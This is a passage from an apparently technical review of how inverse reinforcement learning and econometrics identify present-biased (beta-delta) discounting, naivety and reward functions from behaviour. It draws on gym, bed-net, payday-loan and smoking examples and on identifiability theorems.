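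Abbring and Daljord left partial naivety as an open question, so they didn't show that the mammography model is unidentified. Abbring and colleagues later suggested that it may well be identified. The mammography estimates may therefore be correct, but the theorem gives no grounds for ruling out that other values of β, δ and believed β fit equally well.

### Using changes over time

Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, instead assumes that utilities stay the same from one period to the next. In a problem with a final date, fewer periods remain as that date approaches. Under this assumption, any drift in a person's choices must come from the shrinking number of periods left.

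In the hiking example, suppose people with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 get one chance to exercise before a sunny Saturday. They take it 50% of the time if it comes one day before, 48.7% if two days before and 47.4% if three days before. In log odds, the first drop is 0.0535 and the second is 0.0508. Their ratio is δ, so the learner can estimate δ without observing any wet Saturdays. But each drop is only about 1.3 percentage points, so a slight change in how people feel about exercise from day to day would ruin the estimate.

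Tsubota's theorem covers a more general problem with J states. Besides stable utilities, it needs:

- a sophisticated person whose beliefs about how states change are correct
- at least J − 1 pairs of actions or states that the researcher knows to have equal utility
- at least 3J − 1 periods of data
- enough variation in the choices, which the researcher can check

Under these conditions β and δ have a single solution, which can be found without searching through many candidates. The number of periods required is a serious limitation, though. Five states require 14 periods, and a problem with as many states as the margarine study would require 359. An appendix suggests reducing this number by adding a variable that people can't influence, such as national income, but this works only if their choices don't depend on it.

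Tsubota tested an estimator on simulated people who chose between two actions over 16 periods, with five possible states. The table gives the average estimate over 10,000 simulations, with the standard error in brackets.

| True value | 2,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.85 | 0.80 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.20) |
| δ = 0.90 | 0.82 (0.29) | 0.89 (0.15) |
| β = 0.70 | 0.67 (0.38) | 0.70 (0.29) |
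| δ = 0.75 | 0.68 (0.37) | 0.76 (0.27) |

Tsubota describes this as good performance, and the average estimates do approach the true values. But a researcher has only one dataset, and with 10,000 people and a true β of 0.85, a typical error is large enough to make a present-biased population look perfectly consistent. Estimation was also made easier by an assumption the theorem doesn't require, that utility is a linear function of the state with only two unknown parameters. The estimates of those two parameters were precise, but the estimates of discounting were not.

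### Asking people what they expect

*Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2025) uses new data to get around the problem. The data come from households in rural Odisha, India, that could buy insecticide-treated bed nets on credit and later have them re-treated. Malaria is endemic there and the households believed the nets worked, but nearly half didn't buy one. The researchers asked people how likely they thought malaria was with and without a treated net, and used the answers as the excluded variable. If two households have the same circumstances but different beliefs, they should expect different benefits from a net but mind paying for it today equally.

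Their model has three periods and follows the same steps as the hiking example. Choices in the last period reveal utilities, choices in the second reveal βδ, and choices in the first separate β from δ for sophisticated households. For naive households, choices in the first period only narrow β and δ to a range unless the researchers make further assumptions.

The exclusion restriction fails if beliefs about the future affect how people feel now. Someone who dreads malaria may sleep better from the first night under a net, and a learner would count this immediate relief as patience. The restriction could also fail if people who care more about their health find out more about malaria. Asking people what they believe does avoid the common assumption that their beliefs match the true probabilities.

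For their estimates, Mahajan and colleagues added the assumption that all households share the same δ, which makes β and δ much easier to separate. Time-consistent households have β = 1, so their βδ equals δ, and the researchers can use that value for the other households. They estimate that about a third of the households are time-consistent, half are naive and a sixth are sophisticated. The estimated δ is close to 1, while β is 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones.

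These numbers are extreme. With δ near 1, a β of 0.06 means that a household accepts an immediate cost only if the later benefit is about 17 times as large. The figure depends on the shared δ. If naive households had a δ of 0.5, the same choices in the second period would imply a β of about 0.12. It also depends on assumptions about utility, and β comes out even lower if the model ignores differences in utility between the types. Simulations by Mahajan and colleagues suggest that a sample of this size is enough to estimate the discounting parameters well, a more encouraging result than the other simulations here give. The beliefs data may explain part of the difference, and the shared δ probably does too.

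### Looking for reversals directly

Abbring and colleagues think exclusion restrictions work poorly because they capture preference reversals only indirectly. A learner could assume β = 1, find the δ that fits the later period, and see whether it also fits the earlier one. If it doesn't, and the learner's assumptions about utility are right, the person's preferences must have reversed, and β measures by how much. Without those assumptions, someone who takes one apple today over two tomorrow, but would choose two apples in a year and a day over one in a year, may be present-biased or just hungrier today.

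They suggest looking instead at whether people will restrict their own later choices without any immediate benefit, as a sophisticated person might by locking up their savings. When they wrote, they knew of no study that had formally used such choices to identify β and δ in a dynamic discrete choice model.

The bed net study gives some reason for caution. Households could buy a net alone and decide about re-treatment later, or buy a contract that included two re-treatments. Mahajan and colleagues designed the second contract to appeal to people who expected to put off re-treatment. But the sophisticated households weren't especially interested in it, and the naive ones bought it more often.

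## Whether behaviour shows that a person foresees their own lapses

Knowing a person's β and δ isn't enough to infer what that person expects of themselves. People predict their later choices using their believed β, but a trajectory records only the choices they actually make. Tsubota assumes sophistication for this reason.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, distinguish how often people want to do something in future, how often they expect to, and how often they do. Suppose the effort of a gym visit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, each visit brings a later benefit of 8, β is 0.5 and believed β is 0.75. Looking ahead, this person wants to go whenever the effort is below 8, or 80% of the time. They expect to go 60% of the time but actually go 40%. A sophisticated or fully naive person with the same β and benefit would also go 40% of the time,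 as would a time-consistent person who gets a benefit of only 4.

### Abandoned plans and detours

Alice's unfinished trip to the vegetarian cafe is a typical sign of naivety, and Beth's detour around the donut store is a typical sign of sophistication. But both routes could have other explanations, which a learner can test only by observing Alice and Beth in other conditions.

| Explanation | Alice, who sets out for the cafe but stops for donuts | Beth, who walks around the donut store |
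|---|---|---|
| Naivety (Alice) or sophistication (Beth) | Goes to the nearest donuts if the cafe is closed | Takes the short route if the donut store is closed |
| Noise | Sometimes sets out for donuts and ends up at the cafe | Also wanders off routes that have no temptations |
| False belief | Stops doing it once she knows the shops | Takes the short route once she knows what is open |
| Taste | Walks to the same donut store even if the cafe is closed | Takes the long route even if the donut store is closed |

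These tests don't rule out every other explanation. Someone who hates the smell of frying would also avoid the store only when it was open. So would someone with Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control preferences, who could walk past the donuts but would find it unpleasant. Taking the short route is also only weak evidence of naivety, since a sophisticated person may take it because she expects to resist the donuts.

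Paying to remove an option is stronger evidence that a person foresees their own lapses. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, point out that in the β, δ model, anyone willing to pay for this must be time-inconsistent and know it. Their believed β must therefore be below 1, though it may still be above their true β.

### A task with a deadline

A learner that observes only the time at which people finish a task may learn nothing about their foresight. Heidhues and Strack model a person with one task to finish by a deadline, such as paying a parking fine. Each day, the person sees how unpleasant or rewarding the task would be that day, then does it or waits. Missing the deadline brings a known penalty.

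The observer has ideal data: for each day, the exact probability that someone who hasn't yet done the task does it that day. The observer also knows that each day's payoff is drawn independently from the same distribution, but doesn't know that distribution. In the previous section, the learner knew the distribution of the shocks, but the utilities could be anything.

The person does the task if today's payoff is higher than v(t), the value of waiting:

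v(t) = βδ × G + δ × q × v(t + 1)

Here q is the probability the person assigns to waiting again tomorrow. G is the average payoff they expect from doing the task tomorrow, counting cases in which they expect to wait as zero. The last term has no β because v(t + 1) already includes it. Believed β affects only q and G, by changing what the person expects to do tomorrow.

In this model, everyone becomes more likely to do the task as the deadline approaches. With fewer days left, an easy day is less likely to come, so waiting is worth less and people become willing to do the task on a harder day. Finishing at the last minute is therefore not evidence of present bias, although some researchers have classified people who choose a health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators.

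Heidhues and Strack also prove a converse for people who are either sophisticated or fully naive. For any β and δ, and any completion probabilities that never fall as the deadline approaches, some distribution of daily payoffs produces exactly those probabilities.

For example, suppose δ = 1 and a person must pay a fine by the end of day two or suffer a penalty of 10 later. Each day, the hassle of paying is low with probability 1/2, medium with probability 1/4 and high with probability 1/4.

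| Person | Low, medium and high hassle | Cost of waiting, seen on day one | Pays on day one | Pays on day two if still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 1, 8, 12 | 5 | 50% | 75% |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.5 | 1, 4, 8 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Naive, β = 0.5 | 1, 4, 8 | 1.75 | 50% | 75% |

On day two, the penalty feels like 10 to the time-consistent person and like 5 to the others, so all three pay unless the hassle is high. On day one, all three pay only if the hassle is low. The naive person wrongly expects to pay on day two even if the hassle is 8. This expectation makes waiting look slightly better, but not by enough to change what they do on day one.

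An observer can get an estimate by assuming a particular distribution of payoffs, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. Heidhues and Strack simulate a time-consistent person who has five days to do a task with uniformly distributed payoffs. They give the observer the exact completion probabilities, the true δ, and the true mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, but the wrong shape of distribution. The true β is 1, but the estimate is about 0.82 with a normal distribution, 0.76 with a logistic one and 0.57 with an extreme value one. The logistic case is the most relevant to IRL, because a softmax choice between two actions implies logistic shocks. The normal and logistic models also fit the data almost perfectly, so the observer would have no sign of the mistake. In a variant with a naive person whose β is 0.9, the estimates eventually move further from the truth as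 the observer sees more days.

The theorem doesn't cover partially naive people, because neither of its proofs works for them. It also excludes tasks whose benefits begin as soon as the person finishes.

A learner shouldn't conclude that someone is naive because they turn down an early deadline. If daily payoffs keep coming from the same distribution, a later deadline is never worse for the person, so even a sophisticated procrastinator won't ask for an earlier one. Heidhues and Strack note in a 2019 version of the paper that students in some experiments did set themselves early deadlines. Those students must have expected their circumstances to change, or else the β, δ model doesn't describe them.

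Heidhues and Strack then consider an observer who also knows how much the person values waiting. For an unpleasant task, this is the most the person would pay each evening to have someone else deal with it. In the two-day example, the time-consistent person would pay up to 5 on the first evening and the sophisticated one only 2. More generally, a time-consistent person delays an unpleasant task in the hope of an easier day, and the value of waiting drops quickly as the days run out. It falls more slowly for a present-biased person.

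For a sophisticated person who values money linearly, these amounts narrow β and δ to a set of possible pairs, and that set can be large. In the five-day simulation, any β from 0.82 to 1.28 fits, even if the observer knows that δ is 1. With twenty days, the observer can estimate β closely if they know δ, but otherwise can't rule out a β of 0.84. Heidhues and Strack say that the method extends to partially naive people, but only with numerical calculation.

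### Forecasts set against later choices

In the two-day example, asking each person on the first evening whether they will pay tomorrow would identify the naive one, who would say they certainly will. The other two would put the chance at 75%.

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) compared participants' predictions of their own choices with the choices they later made. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a β of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that participants understood only 9–18% of their own present bias, which puts believed β at about 0.97 or 0.98.

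A wrong forecast can have other causes, though. Augenblick and Rabin also found signs of projection bias, the tendency to assume that future tastes will resemble present ones.

When people buy a gym membership, they spend money based on a forecast of how often they will go. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members with monthly contracts costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit.

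Choosing a flat fee doesn't prove naivety, because a sophisticated person might want a contract that makes each extra visit free. But users predicted 9.5 visits a month and made about 4.2. At 9.5 visits, the average unsubsidised monthly fee of $79 would have been a good deal, at about $8 a visit. Users also waited an average of 2.3 months after their last visit before cancelling, which a desire for commitment doesn't explain.

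Naivety about present bias could explain all of this, but so could overconfidence about one's future efficiency. Forgetting could explain the late cancellations, and pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings other than the forecasts. The study shows that people expected to go far more often than they did, but it doesn't estimate β or believed β.

### What people will pay to change their own behaviour

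Sophisticated and time-consistent people both make accurate forecasts, so forecast accuracy can't distinguish them. Carrera and colleagues instead measure the gap between what people expect to do and what they want to do by asking how much an incentive is worth to them.

Suppose someone expects to make 8 gym visits in the next four weeks, or 9 if they are paid $1 a visit. A time-consistent person should value this incentive at about $8.50, the average of the two forecasts multiplied by $1. Someone who thinks they exercise too little should value it more highly, because it will also get them to the gym. Carrera and colleagues show that the extra amount is approximately

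(1 − believed β) × (b + p/2) × the expected number of extra visits

where b is the later benefit of a visit and p is the payment per visit. If b is $10 and believed β is 0.8, the extra amount is 0.2 × 10.5 × 1 = $2.10, and the person should value the incentive at $10.60. A learner that knows b can work backwards from the $10.60 to believed β.

Carrera and colleagues used this method with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants forecast their visits at payments from $0 to $12 a visit and stated what each payment scheme was worth to them. The researchers then randomly assigned schemes to some participants and recorded their visits for four weeks. They estimated an average β of 0.55 and an average believed β of 0.84. The method assumes that people value small sums of money linearly, and it overestimates believed β if they are risk-averse.

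The same experiment shows why accepting a commitment is much weaker evidence. Participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times. Choosing the conditional $80 makes sense only as a way to motivate oneself, and 64%, 49% and 32% of participants chose it at the three thresholds. But when the researchers offered $80 for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, 27–34% chose that over the certain $80. People who took one kind of contract were more likely to take the other, so self-control can't explain all of these choices.

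Errors in yes-or-no choices don't cancel out across a group. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, 14% will take it, most of them by mistake. Errors in a stated value do average out, provided people are as likely to overstate it as to understate it. Averaging helps a learner estimate believed β for a population, but not for one user.

Carrera and colleagues also showed some participants their past attendance and told them that members tend to overestimate how often they will go. This lowered average believed β from 0.86 to 0.78, so these participants became more sophisticated. They also became less likely to accept a contract for going more often.

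Uncertainty about the future can explain why a commitment contract becomes less attractive to people as they become more aware of their present bias. Participants valued getting themselves to the gym at about $1.78 to $3.00 per extra visit, and the 12-visit contract added about 3.5 visits, worth roughly $6 to $11 in total. Failing would cost $80, so the contract is worthwhile only for someone who puts their chance of failing below about 8% to 13%. Greater awareness of the bias makes failure seem more likely.

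Even people who really want a commitment may misjudge how strong it needs to be. In the earlier gym example, exercise costs 16 now and brings 30 later, and β is 0.5. A later penalty for skipping exercise must be at least 2 to get this person to go. If they believe their β is 0.52, they will expect a penalty of 1 to be enough. They will then skip the gym and pay the penalty.

In the field experiment in John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020), low-income bank clients chose their own savings plans and penalties for missing payments, and 55% defaulted. John suggests that the penalties may have been too low. The clients' choices and defaults together suggest that they expected some difficulty but underestimated it.

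### Accurate forecasts without self-knowledge

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2024) show in *Misinterpreting Yourself* that someone can predict their own behaviour correctly without being sophisticated. In their model, a person remembers what they did but not how strongly they felt like doing it, and never revises their believed β. When they give in more often than they predicted, they conclude that they enjoy the activity more than they thought.

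Suppose the number of cigarettes a smoker smokes each day equals the strength of the craving minus β times the later harm. The smoker estimates the craving by averaging today's feeling with their belief about how strong their cravings usually are. The true average craving is 20, the harm is 10, and β is 0.7, but the smoker believes β is 0.9. The table shows the smoker's average daily consumption.

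| Stage | Cigarettes expected | Cigarettes smoked |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 11 | 13 |
| After long experience | 15 | 15 |
| Just after the harm rises to 15 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Long after the harm rises | 12.5 | 12.5 |

At first, the smoker expects 20 − 0.9 × 10 = 11 cigarettes and smokes 20 − 0.7 × 10 = 13. They explain the difference by concluding that their cravings are usually stronger than 20. This belief makes them smoke more, which strengthens the belief, until they settle on 24 as the usual strength of their cravings. The smoker then predicts 24 − 9 = 15 and smokes (24 + 20)/2 − 7 = 15. The forecast is now correct, but a sophisticated smoker with the same β would smoke only 13.

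The error reappears when something changes. If the harm rises by 5, the smoker expects to cut down by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 cigarettes but cuts down by only 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. They then explain the shortfall by raising their estimate of their cravings again, and their smoking partly rebounds.

Payday loans, small loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday, provide some evidence on whether people foresee their own lapses. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared how likely borrowers thought they were to borrow again with how often they did. The study covered 1,205 borrowers at 41 lending centres in Indiana, according to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*. The least experienced quarter underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, while the rest predicted correctly on average. The study also found that borrowers would pay a premium for an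 incentive to avoid future loans, which implies that they saw themselves as time-inconsistent.

The table lists their estimates, as Heidhues and colleagues report them, alongside those from the other experiments. The last column is (1 − believed β)/(1 − β).

| Study and group | β | Believed β | Share of present bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin, transcription work | 0.83 | 0.97–0.98 | 9–18% |
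| Carrera and colleagues, gym members | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Allcott and colleagues, inexperienced borrowers | 0.73 | 0.92 | 30% |
| Allcott and colleagues, experienced borrowers | 0.86 | 0.86 | 100% |

The gap between believed and measured β is smaller among experienced borrowers, mostly because their measured β is higher and only slightly because their believed β is lower. If experience had taught borrowers about their own present bias, β should have stayed at about 0.73 and believed β should have fallen to that level. Heidhues and colleagues' model predicts a rise in measured β, because an analyst who assumes that borrowers know their own tastes will mistake accurate forecasts for sophistication.

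Allcott and colleagues suggest instead that borrowers knew about their present bias all along and learned how hard repayment is. Heidhues and colleagues reply that experienced borrowers still overestimated how much a reward for borrowing less would change their behaviour, as a naive person would. This evidence favours their account but doesn't settle the matter, because the two groups contain different people, and those who keep borrowing may differ from those who stop.

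The model also explains why people can be good at predicting their own behaviour in familiar situations and bad at it in new ones. They may learn that a particular diet is too hard without learning their true β, which they could apply anywhere, so they start the next diet just as optimistically. People may judge others' present bias better than their own. Heidhues and colleagues cite an experiment by Fedyk in which the average participant understood other people's present bias almost perfectly but was completely naive about their own.

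### What an IRL system would need to observe

The most useful addition to a trajectory would be a person's forecast of how they will respond to a change in incentives, and their actual response. In the smoking example, the predicted drop is 4.5 and the actual drop is 3.5, and the ratio of predicted to actual equals believed β divided by β. This equality depends on the form of the model, and Heidhues and colleagues say the error can be larger or smaller in other models. To estimate believed β itself, the system would also need to know how much the person would pay for the incentive, as in the gym experiment.

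To find out whether people foresee their own lapses, researchers have to ask them what they expect to do. A New Year's resolution, or a list of films saved for later, may record only what they want to do. Paying people for accurate forecasts creates another problem, because it gives them a reason to make the forecasts come true.

A system that can't ask questions could look for choices that are worthwhile only if the person later behaves in a certain way, such as buying a monthly pass instead of paying per visit. Someone who keeps losing money on such choices is probably overestimating what they will do later, though they may be misjudging their free time rather than their self-control. Whichever method the system uses, it should collect forecasts soon after something changes, such as a price or a job. Once people settle into a routine, a naive person's forecasts may be as accurate as a sophisticated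 person's.

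## How much of the reward function the behaviour reveals

Even if a learner knows a person's discount function, their noise level α, and whether they are naive or sophisticated, the person's choices don't determine their rewards, however many the learner observes. Skalse and Abate work out exactly what stays ambiguous, and show that the ambiguity is large enough to change the advice a system would give.

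### Ordinary potential shaping

The behaviour of exponential discounters doesn't fully determine their reward function either. If someone has δ = 0.5, adding 15 units to their reward for buying a gym membership and subtracting 30 from the reward for whatever they do next doesn't change their behaviour. When they are deciding whether to buy, the later loss is discounted to −15 and cancels the bonus. Once they are at the gym, every option is 30 units worse, so they still choose the same one.

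Ng, Harada and Russell described this kind of change in 1999 and called it potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + δ × the average of Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 30 at the gym and 0 elsewhere. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the softmax policy doesn't change.

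Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for a standard softmax agent with a known δ, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour once the learner has chosen a value for each state. They also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the behaviour determines only n(k − 1) numbers and n remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions.

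### The naive and sophisticated versions

Skalse and Abate keep the idea of potential shaping but define it through the values the agent acts on. Two reward functions differ by naive potential shaping if, in every state s, the naive agent's action values under one equal its action values under the other minus some Φ(s). Sophisticated potential shaping is defined the same way, using the sophisticated agent's action values.

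For any reward function and any choice of potentials, a shaped reward of each kind exists (Theorem 5). Softmax probabilities stay the same only if all the action values in a state shift by the same amount, so the policy determines the reward exactly up to sophisticated shaping for a sophisticated agent (Theorem 6) and exactly up to naive shaping for a naive one (Theorem 7).

There is no simple formula for the shaped reward, so it has to be built backwards from the last state. (The printed construction adds the value of what follows where it should subtract it.) The hyperbolic gym example shows why. Suppose we lower the benefits from 30 to 6 and want to hide the change:

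1. The second self gives the benefits a weight of 1/2, so exercising has become 12 units less attractive. Raising its reward from −16 to −4 restores the balance.
2. An exponential first self with δ = 0.5 wouldn't notice either change, because 12/2 − 24/4 = 0. The hyperbolic first self uses weights of 1/2 and 1/3, and 12/2 − 24/3 = −2.
3. A naive first self plans to exercise, so buying is now worth 2 units less to it, and we have to raise the reward for buying from −1 to 1.
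4. A sophisticated first self expects to go home anyway, so the reward for buying stays at −1.

The right correction therefore depends on what the agent expects to do, even though the potentials are the same in both cases.

The exact ambiguity for resolute agents is an open question. Skalse and Abate explain that a resolute agent's values depend on the date while its rewards don't, so some potentials have no matching reward function. This could help the learner. In the earlier example of 2 units now or 3 one step later, the resolute agent weighs the options differently depending on when it started. If those are the only rewards, the learner can recover the 2 and the 3 from both sets of choice probabilities.

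### Predicting an agent with another discount function

The ambiguity is harmless for predicting the same agent in the same situation, because every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same predictions. It matters when the inferred reward is used in a model with a different discount function.

By Theorem 8, if two discount functions differ at any delay that could matter with the given number of states, there is some environment in which the reward learned from one agent does not determine the other's behaviour. This holds whether each agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute. Theorem 9 applies to nearly all environments, requiring only that some action affects the chance of reaching some non-final state. In these environments, unless the two agents give the same weight to a reward one step away, every reward function has an alternative that produces identical behaviour in the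 first agent but different behaviour in the second. The alternative can reverse which action is best for an exponential discounter.

The proof of Theorem 9 constructs such alternatives by adding x to the reward for entering a state and subtracting x/d(1) from the reward for every action taken there. In the gym example, d(1) = 1/2, so setting x = 15 raises the reward for buying by 15 units and lowers the reward for each option at the gym by 30.

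| | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 | 14 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Second self: exercise or go home | −1 or 0 | −31 or −30 |
| Naive first self: buy or go home | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Sophisticated first self: buy or go home | −1 or 0 | −1 or 0 |
| Buying and exercising, with no discounting | 13 | −2 |

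Every difference in value that the hyperbolic agent acts on is the same in both columns, so no record of the person's visits could be evidence for one column over the other.

A patient adviser, who gives all dates equal weight, would tell the person in the first column to buy and exercise, and the person in the second to stay away from the gym. The advice reverses in this way for any exponential adviser whose δ is above about 0.59. An adviser with δ = 0.5 would give each plan the same value in both columns, since 15 − 30 × 0.5 = 0. This is the exception in Theorem 9 for matching one-step discounts.

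The argument so far doesn't depend on hyperbolic discounting. Someone who discounts exponentially with δ = 0.5 would leave a patient adviser with the same two columns. But the adviser can adopt that person's own δ, which gives a consistent standpoint and a well-determined best policy. A hyperbolic discounter's own discount function doesn't give a consistent standpoint, so an adviser who wants one has to use a different function, and then the theorems apply.

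### When the discount function stays the same

Prediction can also fail in cases the theorems don't cover. Suppose the learner watches a naive person and infers the smaller stakes from the construction above, with 1 for buying, −4 for exercising and 6 for the benefits. These rewards fit the naive person's behaviour perfectly. At α = 1, a sophisticated person with these rewards and the same discount function would buy 73% of the time, while one with the original rewards would buy 27%.

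In the version for sophisticated agents, with −1 for buying, a learner can't tell from behaviour whether the person has a self-control problem at the gym. Under the original rewards, the first self would give up as much as 1 unit of reward to make the second self exercise. Under this version's smaller stakes, the first self values buying and exercising at −1 − 4/2 + 6/3 = −1, so it has no use for commitment. The sophisticated person behaves the same way in both cases.

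These two sets of rewards also imply different responses to incentives. If someone offers the sophisticated person 2 units for exercising, the second self prefers to exercise under both sets, and the first self foresees this. The chance of buying rises from 27% to 88% under the original rewards, but only to 50% under the smaller stakes. This couldn't happen with an exponential agent, because adding the same bonus to two reward functions that differ by ordinary shaping leaves them differing by the same shaping.

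### How much restricting the rewards helps

Skalse and Abate's theorems cover problems of bounded length, in which nobody can return to a state they have left, so the date is in effect part of the state. The theorems also allow any reward function. The learner must therefore allow for people who hate exercise on Monday and love it on Tuesday, and for people who lose 30 units by going home from a gym but nothing by going home from the shop.

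Assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the date can remove much of the ambiguity. For agents who discount exponentially and face a final date, Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which such a reward is identified up to a constant, provided the learner knows the payoff at the end. If each action has only one possible outcome, and the person can stay in the starting state or reach any other state within m steps, then m + 1 steps are enough to identify the reward. The learner gets the information by seeing how the person acts in the same state with different amounts of time left.

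Another restriction is that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. Buying at the start would then have to give the same immediate reward as going home, which would rule out both the altered gym rewards and the original ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a milder restriction for rewards that vary over time, where they change only rarely or combine a few shared features.

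#### Known payoffs

The hiking example treated the reward of one action in each state as known, which is the econometricians' usual remedy. As Rawat and Rust explain, this supplies one known reward for each number the behaviour leaves free. The same backward calculation works for naive and sophisticated agents if each episode has a last step. In the gym example, suppose the learner knows that going home is worth 0 from either place and that the benefits are worth 30. The learner can then calculate from the second self's log odds that exercising is worth −16, and from the first self's that buying is worth −1.

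All three facts are necessary. Knowing only that going home is worth 0 rules out the altered rewards but not the smaller stakes. For a sophisticated person, the undiscounted value of buying and exercising is then B/2 − 2, where B is the value of the benefits. This is positive whenever B is above 4, so a rough estimate of B would be enough for a patient adviser, as long as it came from a source other than the person's choices.

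Rawat and Rust call the assumption of a known payoff "far from innocuous". If the altered rewards were true and the learner assumed that going home from the gym was worth 0, it would recover the original rewards exactly. Those rewards would fit the behaviour perfectly, but the learner would recommend a plan that leaves the person 2 units worse off than staying at home. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation to select one reward function from those that fit. The estimate is then unique, but it is correct only if the normalisation is true of the person.

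### Several environments

Cao and colleagues propose observing two agents who share a reward function but have different discount factors or face different environments. Each agent's policy determines the reward function except for one unknown number per state. Because the agents share a reward function, the rewards inferred from their policies must be equal for every state and action, which gives a system of linear equations for the unknown numbers. If the discount factors or environments differ enough, only a constant added to every reward remains unknown.

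Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition researchers can check. With n states, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. All 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states met the condition. It also held in a grid of 100 squares when the two agents differed only in how often they slipped, or only in their discount factors.

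The method fails when part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. A learner could add 5 units to every action's reward on rainy days without changing any choice, so observing more agents cannot identify the reward. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since nobody can act on it. Rolland and colleagues give a second condition under which every reward that fits the observed agents also leads to the best policy in a new environment. In a windy grid, observing agents under four different wind patterns was enough to plan for any other pattern, though the reward was still unidentified.

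Their example of a firm deciding how much to invest combines several environments with a restricted reward. The firm's productivity varies outside its control, and observing the firm at two levels of productivity volatility gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify an unrestricted reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same data identified it exactly.

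A learner that can choose the environments does better still. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With people, Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person as their circumstances change, which is more realistic than finding two people with identical rewards. The changes need to be substantial. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can produce large errors in the reward.

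All these results assume exponential discounting, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have proved counterparts for naive or sophisticated agents. But the gym example suggests that the approach would carry over. Suppose new members have to wait a day before their first visit, and the wait itself is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The altered rewards add 15 units for buying and subtract 30 at the gym. The wait puts everything at the gym one step further away, so the 30 units count for only 10 at the time of purchase and no longer cancel the 15.

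| Chance of buying at α = 1, with a one-day wait | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 76% | 99.8% |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 98% |

A few dozen purchase decisions would be enough to show which column is right. The wait wouldn't separate the smaller stakes from the original rewards, because a sophisticated person expects to go home from the gym without exercising however long they have to wait, and so buys 27% of the time under both. To separate them, the learner needs a change that affects exercise itself. If the benefits came a day later, people already at the gym would exercise 12% of the time under the smaller stakes and 0.2% under the original rewards.

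## When the assumed bias is wrong or must be learned

The learners in the previous sections mostly had the right model of the person. A learner with the wrong model can reach bad conclusions, as when Peysakhovich's rational learner inferred that dieters liked donuts. Nobody has a perfect model of a real person, so it matters how much a partly wrong model distorts the inferred rewards.

### Long plans magnify small errors

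In a 2017 blog post, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans warned that a learner can predict a person's behaviour well while being badly wrong about their values. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small mistake elsewhere might bring it below 99%, and a learner that picks the more accurate model would then pick the wrong one.

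It is easy to make such a mistake with the discount factor. If each boring day has a utility of −1, someone who doesn't discount will start the task if the goal is worth more than 99. With δ = 0.95 per day, starting makes sense only if the goal is worth more than about 3,200. With δ = 0.96, the figure is about 1,400. An error of 0.01 in δ can more than double the minimum value a learner infers for the goal.

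Steinhardt and Evans also noted that companies usually have short records of many people rather than long records of each. Short records are a particular problem for detecting preference reversals, because the learner needs to see both a person's plan and the same person's later choice. Even long records are incomplete. A website's logs may show a student reading course notes every night, but not the exam the student was preparing for.

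### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could avoid assuming a bias by learning the rule that turns a person's rewards into behaviour. They simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or unbiased. They simulated each type with and without softmax noise.

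A neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm represented the unknown rule. Shah and colleagues trained it in two ways:

- With known rewards, the network learned the rule from 7,000 grids whose rewards the learner knew. The learner then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000.
- Without known rewards, the network first learned to imitate an optimal agent. The learner then adjusted the network and its reward estimates together to fit the behaviour in 8,000 grids.

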